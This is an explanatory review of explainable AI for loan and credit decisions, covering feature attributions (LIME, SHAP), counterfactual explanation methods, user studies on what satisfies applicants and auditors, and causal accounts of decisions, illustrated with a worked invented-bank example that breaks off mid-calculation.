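# What kinds of explanation of machine learning decisions satisfy auditors and users

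## Who asks for an explanation and what it is for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into making the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from past examples, such as earlier loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks, insurers, employers and public offices use these models to sort people, and when an output counts against a person, someone usually wants to know why.

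Official bodies disagree about what an explanation should contain. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial supervisors, collects several definitions of explainability. US regulators define it as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as helping the people affected by an outcome understand how it came about, using information that is easy to follow. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, defines it as the degree to which someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A page of equations could meet the US definition but not the other two.

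### A decision as features, score and threshold

Most of the models at issue take in a list of features, which are items of input such as income, and turn them into one number, the score. The institution makes one decision if the score is below a threshold and the other if it is at or above the threshold. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) write the model as a function f, the score of a person with features x as f(x), and the threshold as t.

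Take an invented bank with this model:

score = 2 × income (in units of €10,000) − 3 × open loans + 1 × years in current job

The bank approves a loan if the applicant scores 8 or more. One applicant earns €30,000, has one open loan and has spent two years in her job. The table compares her with the bank's average applicant and shows the points from each feature in brackets.

| | Income | Open loans | Years in job | Score | Decision |
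|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | €30,000 (+6) | 1 (−3) | 2 (+2) | 5 | Refusal |
| The average applicant | €40,000 (+8) | 1 (−3) | 4 (+4) | 9 | Approval |

A local explanation accounts for a single output, here the 5. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants, and this bank's formula is itself a global explanation. The two hardly differ for a formula this simple, because an open loan lowers every applicant's score by three points. In a more complex model, an extra loan might lead to one applicant's rejection and make no difference to another, so a local explanation that is true for one applicant can be false for another.

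The bank's formula is also an interpretable model, one whose structure a person can follow. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve the term for models whose decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for humans to handle. Large neural networks and large collections of decision trees do not qualify. They need a post-hoc explanation, one computed after the fact for a model that was not built to be read. LIME, a popular post-hoc method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are a feature attribution, a list of numbers for how much each feature pushed the output up or down. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 user studies, report both distinctions (local or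 global, interpretable or post-hoc) among the usual ways of sorting explanations.

LIME's weighted sum is an approximation, as are most post-hoc explanations. They can leave out odd cases or misdescribe what the model computes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of the model. An interpretable model largely avoids the problem because the model is its own explanation. The usual argument for opaque models, whose workings a given person cannot or does not understand, is that they predict better. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, accept this for many tasks, but interpretable models can come close to opaque ones on well-structured data with meaningful features, which is common in lending. Institutions often choose the opaque model anyway, because it scores better on the data at hand, takes less preparation or is available ready-made. There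 is a separate dispute about whether opacity or poor communication is to blame when explanations fail.

### The applicant, the loan officer and the auditor

Three people might ask the invented bank "why?", and they would not mean the same thing by it.

The applicant is an affected person, someone the bank used the model to make a decision about. She wants to know why the bank refused her a loan rather than granting it, whether it has a wrong figure on file, and what would have to change. Liao and Varshney give people in her position two aims. One is recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. The other is contesting, which means challenging the decision as wrong so that the bank reverses it. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people affected by algorithmic decisions need to know, adds accountability, since an explanation can help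 establish who is answerable for the outcome. In some places she also has a legal right to an explanation.

The loan officer who sees a 5 on the screen has to decide whether to accept it. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which derives its audiences from legal requirements, describes two versions of this job. Some staff must validate every output before the institution acts on it, while others monitor the system as it runs and step in to stop it. Staff who validate single files need local explanations, and those who monitor the system need a global sense of where the model tends to go wrong. The same person can need both at different times. In Liao and Varshney's example, a doctor with a risk-assessment tool wants an overview when first learning to use it, and the reasons for one patient's score when treating that patient.

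The applicant and the loan officer are both users, because they receive an explanation in order to understand or act on an output. The auditor checks the model on behalf of other people. Auditors here include a bank's internal audit staff, outside firms, validators who test a model independently of its developers, and supervisory authorities. They check whether the model behaves acceptably for everyone the bank will score and whether the bank's account of the model is right. Some of this work needs no explanation. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes how researchers audit an algorithm by feeding it new inputs and reviewing the outputs for bias, without knowing how its makers designed it. The paper calls this method valuable but too slow to extend to large numbers of algorithms.

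*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors require a formality that may conflict with the simplicity end users look for. International guidance for insurance supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, concludes that auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than policyholders do. The data scientists who build and repair models are a fourth audience, and *Meaningful XAI* observes that researchers designed explanation methods primarily for them. As a result, the feature attribution an applicant receives is often output designed for debugging, reworded to be friendlier.

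Liao and colleagues tried to list the questions people actually ask by interviewing 20 designers about 16 machine learning applications. They gathered more than 50 user questions in nine categories, and no single explanation method answers all of them. Several of the questions closely fit the applicant, who wants to know why the outcome wasn't different and how to get a different one. Questions about the model's overall logic, performance and training data look more like an auditor's.

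### Four senses of "satisfy"

Felt satisfaction is how good, fair or sufficient people say an explanation is, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely known scale for one part of it, the degree to which users feel they understand a system. Respondents rate an explanation on qualities such as whether it is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete and serves their goals. To test whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate examples of each, on subjects such as how cruise control works. Good explanations averaged about 43 points and bad ones 30. The trial was tiny, and the bad explanations were obviously bad because they were sparse, padded with irrelevant details and partly wrong. Explanations that are fluent and correct but empty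 would be a harder test of the scale.

Tested understanding is how well people can predict what the model will do. A researcher shows someone the explanation, then a new case, and records their prediction. For the invented bank, the case might be an applicant with €50,000, two open loans and three years in the job. The score is 10 − 6 + 3 = 7, so someone who understands the model will predict a refusal.

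Ability to act means that the explanation helps the affected person get a better decision, through recourse or by contesting the original one. It is measured by whether a new application succeeds or a challenge overturns the decision. A true explanation can fail this test. Günther and colleagues imagine an applicant with $4,000 in her account whose bank suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. She saves for two years and reapplies, assuming that being two years older will make no difference. If the model is sufficiently irregular, her age might matter, and the bank could refuse her again even though its explanation was correct when she received it.

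Verifiability matters mostly to auditors. An explanation is verifiable if someone other than its author can check it against the model. An auditor with access to the bank's model can easily verify the claim that an open loan lowers the score by three points by submitting two files that differ only in that loan and comparing the scores. Many explanations are never checked this way. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and nearly a quarter either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

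### An explanation that pleases without informing

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a harder test that Hoffman and colleagues' trial did not include. They asked 189 Americans to choose the ages at which fictional people should start drawing Social Security, the US public pension, to collect the most money over their lifetimes. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. A third of them saw only the answers. Another third also got an explanation that merely restated the answer, for instance that filing at 70 brings this individual the most benefits in the long run. The remaining third got a reason they could apply to other cases, such as that this person will live long, so filing later brings in more because it raises the monthly payments. Everyone then decided ten new cases without help.

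In a test of understanding, people who had read the reusable reasons missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those given empty explanations and 2.9 for those given none. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant, and the empty ones did no better than no explanation. Yet people given either kind were equally satisfied with the computer agent that supplied it.

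Satisfaction was equal on only one of the three questionnaire measures. For how much the explanations seemed to help, the data were inconclusive about whether they differed or were equivalent. Shymanski and colleagues also wrote the explanations by hand, for a pension calculator rather than a machine learning model. Still, the experiment shows that explanations with different content can receive similar satisfaction ratings even when a ten-question test detects the difference.

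Explanations can also help people understand a model without making them trust it more. In an experiment by Wang and Yin, described in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), counterfactual explanations made people better at predicting a model's outputs but did not reliably raise their confidence or trust in it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people rate their own understanding lower once they have to apply it. A questionnaire may therefore produce different ratings of the same explanation depending on whether people complete it before or after a test.

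Most explanation methods have not been tested with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability but could confirm a study with human participants in only 128 (0.7%). That figure is probably too low, because they searched for such studies only in papers whose titles or abstracts contained certain phrases about human testing. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences and found human studies in 11%. The studies also vary in quality. Suh and colleagues note that many of those they read consisted of asking participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no, which measures only how satisfied participants felt.

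### Miller's review and the three families of explanation

Much of the later work on what people want from explanations builds on *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review published in a journal in 2019. Miller criticized XAI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for decades. He surveyed more than 250 publications from those fields, focusing on everyday explanations of particular events, and highlighted findings that he thought most people in artificial intelligence did not know.

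One is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why P happened want to know why it happened rather than some Q that they had expected, which Miller calls the foil. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on the review, adds that this often makes the question easier, because the answer needs only the difference between the two cases and not every cause of the event. In the loan example, the answer changes with the foil. If the applicant asks why she was refused when the average applicant is approved, the answer is her income and her short time in the job, but not her open loan, because the average applicant has one too. If she asks why she was refused rather than approved, as she would have been with no open loan, the answer is the loan alone.

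Miller also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. When they explain one, they pick one or two causes out of many, with some bias, and fit the choice to what they think the listener already believes. Causes also satisfy people better than statistics do. Telling a loan applicant that people with her score often default will not satisfy her unless she is also given a reason. These findings describe what people accept from one another in conversation, and they apply better to applicants than to auditors. Two causes out of fifty may be enough for an applicant, but an auditor also has to consider the other forty-eight.

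Three families of explanation are meant to meet these demands. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision. For example, with no open loan, the applicant would have scored 8 and been approved. A causal explanation describes what produced the decision, either inside the model, where the open loan took three points off her score, or in the world, where something made her income low and something makes people in debt more likely to default. A similarity-based explanation points to comparable cases and how the bank decided them, such as an earlier applicant with the same income, one loan and three years in the job, who scored 6 and was also refused. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) connects this kind of explanation to the principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment, much as courts follow precedent. The families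 can overlap. A past applicant who matched the refused one in everything except the open loan, and was approved, is both a similar case and a counterfactual.

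## Counterfactual explanations and how they are found

Many methods for finding counterfactual explanations build on the one that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earned £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. They wrote with EU data protection law in mind, and wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. They thought explanations could do this without describing the model's internal workings, which in a modern neural network can involve millions of interacting variables.

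A counterfactual also avoids the approximation in methods such as LIME, because the model gives the altered file the other decision, and anyone with access to the model can submit the file and check. But many counterfactuals are usually true of the same person, so somebody has to choose among them, and readers tend to conclude more from the chosen one than it states.

### The search for a nearby approval

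Developers train a model by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit past examples. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the applicant's file instead. If x is her real file, x′ an altered copy, f(x′) the copy's score and y′ the score she needs, the method looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the target score, and the second is the distance between the altered file and the real one. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily a miss counts. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target.

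To measure distance, the method takes the change in each feature, divides it by how much that feature typically varies, and adds up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features of (size of the change ÷ MAD of the feature)

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. For income, it is the median gap between an applicant's income and the median income. Dividing the change in each feature by that feature's MAD puts euros, loans and years on one scale, and makes a change count for less if applicants differ a lot on that feature.

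The invented bank's applicant scores 5 and needs 8. Suppose the MADs are €10,000 for income, one for open loans and four years for time in the job. An extra point of score then adds 0.5 units of distance through income, 0.33 through loans and 0.25 through time in the job, so the search increases her time in the job. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for missing the target score is so small that the best compromise is 1.75 extra years and a score of 6.75. With λ at 1, it is 2.875 extra years and a score of 7.875, and as λ rises further the answer approaches three years and a score of 8. A template can turn the result into a sentence such as "If you had spent five years in your job instead of two, the bank would have approved your loan."

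With most real models, the search can settle on an altered file that is better than similar files but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

They found that the choice of search program is fairly unimportant, but the choice of distance measure matters a lot. Adding up absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short. If the bank added up squared differences instead, the search would spread the change across more features, and the bank would advise the applicant to earn about €2,070 more, stay 1.7 years longer and have a third of a loan less.

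Wachter and colleagues got similarly nonsensical results with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With squared, unscaled differences, the method gave race fractional and negative values, although the data recorded it only as 0 or 1. Once they forced race to be 0 or 1, the method's answer for one student was to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4. With plain differences scaled by MAD, the answer for the same student was to raise the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9 and keep the grades unchanged.

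### Three true answers for one applicant

The applicant could raise her score to exactly 8 by spending three more years in the job, earning €15,000 more, or clearing her loan. All three explanations are equally true of the model. She could also combine changes, such as earning €5,000 more and spending two more years in the job.

The distance measure determines which counterfactual is chosen, and the choice depends on who else has applied. A second bank might use the same formula and threshold but have applicants who differ more in income (a MAD of €20,000) and less in time in the job (a MAD of two years).

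| Change that lifts the score to 8 | Distance at the first bank | Distance at the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| €15,000 more income | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| One loan fewer | 1 | 1 |
| Three more years in the job | 0.75 | 1.5 |

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) criticizes using the spread of past data to compare changes, because two lenders whose models treat an applicant identically could then give her different advice. In the paper's example, one lender's data equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income and a competitor's data equate it with $10,000. The first lender would tell her to stay in her job, and the second would tell her to earn more. The paper argues that changes should be compared by how much money, effort or time they would require of the applicant, which the spread of past data doesn't show.

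A lender can partly sidestep the choice by offering several options. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a program that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for a whole set of altered files at once. It minimises this quantity:

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the real file − λ₂ × diversity

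The diversity term is the determinant of a matrix of pairwise similarities between the options. For two options, it equals 1 − s², where s is their similarity, 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between them). The term is 0 for two identical options, 0.75 for two options one unit apart, and nearly 1 for two very different ones.

DiCE also differs in how it penalises options that miss the target score. Many models output a number between 0 and 1 and approve applicants above 0.5. A program that aims for 1 will suggest bigger changes than the applicant needs, so DiCE stops penalising an option's score once it is safely past the threshold. DiCE is still widely used, and *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) includes it among its standard baselines.

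On data about bail, income, credit risk and loans, Mothilal and colleagues found that DiCE produced much more varied options than earlier methods. They also tested whether a set of counterfactuals can teach a reader how the model behaves near the applicant. In place of a reader, they used a simple program that predicted the decision on each new case from the most similar example it had seen. It did about as well as LIME, which suggests that the counterfactuals contain information a reader could learn from, but the researchers did not test this with people.

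Neither closeness nor variety guarantees sensible advice. Mothilal and colleagues point out that changing each feature separately can produce advice to get a higher degree and become younger. They propose using causal rules to filter out such results. They also let the user set limits, such as a ceiling on income, or specify which features can change.

Researchers call a counterfactual plausible if it resembles a person who could exist, and actionable if the person receiving it could make the change. Plausibility does not always help the reader. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues in which people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

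Actionable advice leaves out whatever the applicant cannot change. Barocas and colleagues warn that it could hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race, and lead people to believe that the outcome was under their control. In the law school example, the explanations for two black students included being white, which showed that the network used race. But Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

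US credit law has long required a different kind of explanation, a short list of the "principal reasons" for a refusal. Official guidance suggests that lenders choose the features on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. The invented bank's notice would then list income and time in the job but not the loan, although clearing the loan would reverse the decision. According to Barocas and colleagues, principal reasons show people what counted against them, which they may be owed even if they can't do anything about it, while counterfactuals show them how to get a different result.

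*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) derives five types of counterfactual from nine formal requirements. Nearly all existing methods produce the same type, a set of new values that reverses the decision when someone puts them into this one person's file. The same values may not reverse it for other people. Having no open loan gets the applicant approved, but someone with €20,000, no loans and two years in the job would score 6 and be refused. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can, for every model, always give an answer, use only values the person does not already have, and guarantee that those values would bring a different decision for everyone who has them.

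### Whether people prefer the closest change

Most methods treat the closest change as the easiest one. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested whether people agree. They generated artificial loan applications with five features and trained a simple model to accept or reject them. Twenty online workers each looked at 20 rejected applications and picked the more acceptable of two possible remedies for each. The workers chose the closer remedy in 63.81% of cases.

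That figure covers only pairs in which closeness disagreed with a second measure, so it does not mean that closeness fails a third of applicants. The second measure counted some changes as harder than others, using weights the researchers had set themselves. It did worse, matching participants' choices in only about 36% of cases. Participants' comments suggest that this was because people ranked the features in very different orders. One, for example, would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less.

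Choudhury and colleagues then interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, each participant made 25 choices between remedies, which the researchers used to estimate how hard that person found it to change each feature. In the second, participants chose between the closest remedy and one that was easier according to their own estimates. They chose the personalized remedy 80.2% of the time. Interviewers also made remedies gradually more demanding until the participant rejected them, and found clear limits. One person would not consider any remedy that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the figures made no difference.

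Choudhury and colleagues used these results to build a two-step rule, which discards any remedy that exceeds a personal limit and then picks the one with the lowest personal cost. The rule predicted 27 of 32 choices, but they acknowledge that they derived it from the same interviews. Participants also only imagined being refused, so the study measures which remedies appeal to people, not whether they could carry them out. Even so, the increase from 64% to 80% is a good reason to ask applicants what they can change before running the search.

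*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) compares UFCE, a method of this kind, with DiCE. UFCE builds the user's feedback into the search. Of the 101 people who took part in the game-like online study, 70 completed it successfully, including 24 in a control group. Those who received UFCE's explanations did better at the task, understood more, relied more on the suggestions, and reported more satisfaction and trust than those who received DiCE's. The size of the advantage is uncertain because only 46 people were split between the two methods and the results exclude nearly a third of the original participants.

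Giving users more control does not always help, however. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) had 64 students explore a model for half an hour using counterfactuals from a modified version of DiCE. One group had fixed settings, another had settings that the computer varied at random, and the third used sliders to make each feature more or less likely to change. The groups did equally well on a test of understanding and were equally satisfied with the explanations. However, the group with sliders found the work the most demanding and frustrating, and the group with fixed settings felt they understood the most.

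The tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. Kölmel and colleagues gave the features meaningless labels, A to F, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already believed about loans or jobs, but this also left participants with no reason to prefer changing one feature over another. Control over the search is useful to someone who knows she can't move house or work more hours, but it may be only a burden to someone trying to work out how a model behaves. The groups were also too small to reliably detect a moderate difference.

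### What readers infer from a single counterfactual

A person who acts on a counterfactual explanation has to rely on assumptions that the explanation doesn't guarantee. Günther and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose bank advises her to raise her account balance. She will naturally assume that an even higher balance would also work (monotonicity), and that the advice will still hold if other details of her file shift in the meantime (stability of the counterfactual). She may also assume that people in similar circumstances would get the same advice (stability around the input).

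Monotonicity holds at the invented bank because extra income always raises the score. It fails in a hypothetical model from Barocas and colleagues, which favours people with two to four years in their job and turns down those with five or more. An applicant told that she needed more time in her job could wait too long and still be turned down.

Stability is a problem even at the invented bank. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient change stops at the threshold and leaves no margin. If the applicant pays off her loan from savings, she scores exactly 8, but if her income has meanwhile fallen to €29,000, she scores 7.8 and the bank refuses her again.

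One remedy is to replace the single point with a range, such as an income between two stated amounts. VanNostrand and colleagues tested this with 252 Americans, who saw loan refusals by a model that used four features. Half received a single set of values that would have led to approval, and the other half received a range for each feature, with approval guaranteed for any application inside all the ranges. Both versions came as a table, as text or as a diagram. Participants answered 12 questions about which change would work, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application was closest to causing a refusal.

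People shown ranges answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, against 5.46 for people shown single points. They also felt they understood more and were more satisfied. Using diagrams instead of text made no detectable difference to understanding, but people with diagrams finished about two minutes sooner. Of the 125 participants shown single points, 45 described judging a new application by whether it was close to the suggested values. This method is unreliable because a nearby application can fall on the wrong side of the threshold while a distant one succeeds. Of the 127 participants shown ranges, 59 described checking whether the application's values fell inside them, and only 14 relied on closeness.

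Some advantage was likely, because ranges contain more information than points and several of the questions in effect asked whether a case fell inside them. But the gap is very large for a change that a lender could make without altering the model. Ranges still left some questions unanswered. Across both versions, 69 participants couldn't see why the model favored particular values, especially when the advice was to borrow more, and a few suspected the lender was predatory.

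Günther and colleagues' proposal, the explanation card, applies the same idea to a whole letter of refusal. The bank first computes how far the applicant's file can vary before the advice stops working, and then tells her in plain language. Their sample card comes from a simple model trained on old German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. It then adds that:

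- more than 100 marks is fine, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account
- housing and other possible credits have no influence on the prediction
- changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision
- applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 marks get the same refusal and the same advice.

A card for the invented bank could say that clearing the loan will work as long as the applicant keeps her job and her income stays at €30,000 or more. She would then know not to let her income fall below that level. The card also makes the provider responsible for stating what the explanation supports, which an ordinary counterfactual leaves the applicant to guess. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative about the model, in a technical sense, if it has either form of stability, and uninformative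 if it has neither.

For an irregular model, the card might show that the advice holds only within a tiny region. This would usefully warn the applicant not to rely on it, but would bring her no closer to a loan. The sample card is also vague, since "such as" leaves her unsure which other changes are risky. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misunderstanding.

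### From a changed file to a changed life

The card describes the lender's model at one moment. Lenders routinely retrain their models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change, and an applicant who spends three years following the advice may find that the lender now uses a different one. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should therefore treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that if the applicant makes the changes, the lender has to grant the loan whatever its new model predicts. This would protect her completely against changes in the model, but it would oblige lenders to approve some people whom their new models rate as bad risks.

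Barocas and colleagues list several other assumptions that must hold for advice about features to be useful. One is that each change in a feature corresponds to something the applicant can do. "Earn €15,000 more" could mean a raise, longer hours or a new job, but a new job would reset her years of service to zero. She would then score 6 and the bank would refuse her again. Predicting such effects takes a causal model.

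Another assumption is that the loan is the only thing at stake. Advice to stay in a job is bad for an applicant who needs to leave it for better health insurance. The lender could tailor its advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues point out that collecting all this to respect her choices would invade her privacy.

The methods also assume a yes-or-no decision, but lenders set interest rates too. An applicant who follows an explanation may be approved at a high rate without learning how to qualify for a lower one, or that a lower one exists. Since the lender chooses which outcome the counterfactual targets, it could choose the loan that earns it the most. It could do this without giving a false explanation, because it can choose among many true ones.

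A lender would have less room to steer the applicant if it offered several options, a range for each feature or a tool for trying out changes, but it would also reveal more of the model. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist once an explanation reveals enough to threaten their intellectual property. Counterfactuals appealed to businesses partly because they kept the model private.

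## Causal explanations and the difference between model and world

Someone who asks what caused a refusal may want to know which items in the applicant's file led the bank's model to give a score of 5, or what makes borrowers repay their loans or default. The bank can answer the first question by altering the file and running the model again. This cannot answer the second, because a model contains only patterns from past records. If people who stayed longer in their jobs repaid more often, the model will rate applicants with more years in the job more favorably, whether steady work helps people repay or careful people tend to keep their jobs.

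An auditor who wants to know how the bank arrived at a score mostly needs to know about causes in the model. An applicant who plans to act on the explanation also needs to know about causes in the world, because she will be changing her circumstances, and her file will change only as a result.

### Dividing a score among the features

Feature attribution is a common way to explain which inputs produced an output. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team game among the players. In SHAP the features are the players, and the formula divides up the gap between the applicant's score and the average score. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the widely used version. In a model with d features, the share of feature j is:

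Φⱼ = sum, over every set J of the other features, of [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

Here v(J) is the average score the model gives when the features in J have the applicant's values and the rest have values taken from other applicants. The second bracket is the change in that average when the program also fills in the applicant's value for j. This change can depend on which of the applicant's values the program has already filled in, so the formula averages over every possible order. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in J come before j. In it, |J| is the number of features in J, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1.

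At the invented bank, the average score is 9. Filling in the applicant's income of €30,000 lowers it to 7, filling in her one open loan leaves it at 7, and filling in her two years in the job lowers it to 5. The attributions are therefore −2 for income, 0 for loans and −2 for years in the job, which add up to the gap of −4. The order makes no difference here because the bank's formula adds up points. It would matter at a bank that deducted four points from people who had both missed a payment and recently moved house, but nothing for either alone. If an applicant who had done both were compared with someone who had done neither, the first feature filled in would change nothing and the second would lower the score by four points. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets −2.

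LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near the applicant. From a family of simple formulas, it picks the formula g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

sum, over the altered copies z of her file, of [ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² ] + Ω(g)

The squared term is the error from using g in place of the model f. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the real file more closely, and Ω(g) penalizes complicated formulas. Without the penalty, and with the features in their original units, LIME would recover the invented bank's own weights. LIME would then give the loan −3, and SHAP would give it 0.

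| Feature | SHAP attribution | LIME weight | Change that would bring approval by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | +2 per €10,000 | €15,000 more |
| Open loans | 0 | −3 per loan | one loan fewer |
| Years in job | −2 | +1 per year | three years more |

All of these figures are true of the model. SHAP can give the loan a 0 even when clearing it is worthwhile, because SHAP compares her with other people, who also have one loan on average, while the counterfactual compares her with a changed version of herself. If she takes the 0 to mean that her loan doesn't matter, she will overlook one of the three changes that would get her approved.

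The SHAP figures also depend on which applicants the bank compares her with. Suppose the bank compared her only with approved applicants, who averaged €40,000, no loans and four years in the job. The average score would be 12, and her loan would get a SHAP value of −3. An auditor needs to know the comparison group before interpreting a SHAP value of zero.

People who use these methods professionally also misread them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists mistaken claims from published research, such as that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's attribution. At the invented bank, this would mean that another year in the job would lose the applicant two points, when it would gain her one. Other researchers treat attributions as facts about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examined business research papers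 that relied on SHAP or LIME and judged the interpretation of results problematic in 42.5% of them. Some recommended features with positive average SHAP values on the grounds that those features have positive effects on the outcome.

An attribution can mislead about the world even if the model is accurate, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows with an example that carries over to lending. A missed payment can result from money trouble or from an error in the bank's payment system. A model that predicts money trouble will count a missed payment against an applicant, but less heavily if the file also records a system error, because the error explains the missed payment. The system error therefore gets an attribution in the applicant's favour, although it doesn't improve the applicant's finances. *cc-Shapley* corrects this by building causal knowledge, which somebody has to supply, into the calculation.

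### The cause of a single decision

SHAP divides a score among all the features, but someone who asks for "the cause" of a refusal may want to know which facts made the difference. In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a widely used definition of this kind of causation, called actual causation, which Halpern revised in 2015. The definition uses a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for how each one depends on the others. For a bank's software, the equations are the steps of the program.

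The simplest test for a cause is whether the refusal would have happened without it. Income, the loan and years in the job are all causes of the refusal at the invented bank by this test, because changing any one of them could have led to approval. The loan is a cause even though its SHAP value is 0.

The simple test fails when several causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose another bank refuses everyone who earns less than €35,000 and everyone who has an open loan. The same applicant meets both conditions, so she would still have been refused if only her income or only the loan had been different. By the simple test, neither fact caused the refusal, which can't be right.

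Halpern and Pearl's earlier definition deals with this by allowing a test under changed circumstances. If we imagine that she has no loan, her income decides the outcome, so income is a cause, and the same reasoning makes the loan a cause. Halpern's stricter 2015 version lets us hold other variables fixed only at the values they really had. Under this version, the low income and the loan are two parts of a single cause. This fits the applicant's needs better, since she would have to change both to get approved.

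Holding variables at their real values also makes the order of the steps matter. Suppose the bank's program checks income first and stops at the first broken rule. It refuses the applicant for her income and never reaches the loan rule. If we hold fixed the fact that the loan rule produced no refusal and then raise her income, the program approves her, so her income is the cause and her loan is not. Yet this program refuses exactly the same people as one that always checks both rules. An auditor who can only submit files and read the decisions cannot tell the two programs apart, and so cannot establish the actual cause. Even an auditor with full access to a large neural network has no ready-made list of meaningful steps to test, and researchers have to look for them inside the network.

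### Advice that allows for side effects

Structural causal models can also describe the applicant's circumstances instead of the bank's software, but then nobody has written the equations down. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, used these models to work out how a person's action changes their whole file, whereas ordinary methods for finding counterfactuals assume a person can change each feature on its own. The word "counterfactual" adds to the confusion. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) explains that researchers who study causes use counterfactuals to estimate the effect of an intervention on an outcome, while researchers in explainable AI use them to explain a prediction. Karimi and colleagues prefer to call counterfactual explanations of predictions "contrastive".

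In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 gets only to $200,000. A counterfactual explanation would advise a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in this position save 30% of their salary, so that:

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

U stands for everything else that affects the balance. The calculation has three steps:

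1. Work out U from the real file. It is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500.
2. Carry out an action, such as a raise to $85,000, by setting the salary to that value. Researchers write this as do(salary := 85,000).
3. Recalculate whatever depends on the salary. The balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000.

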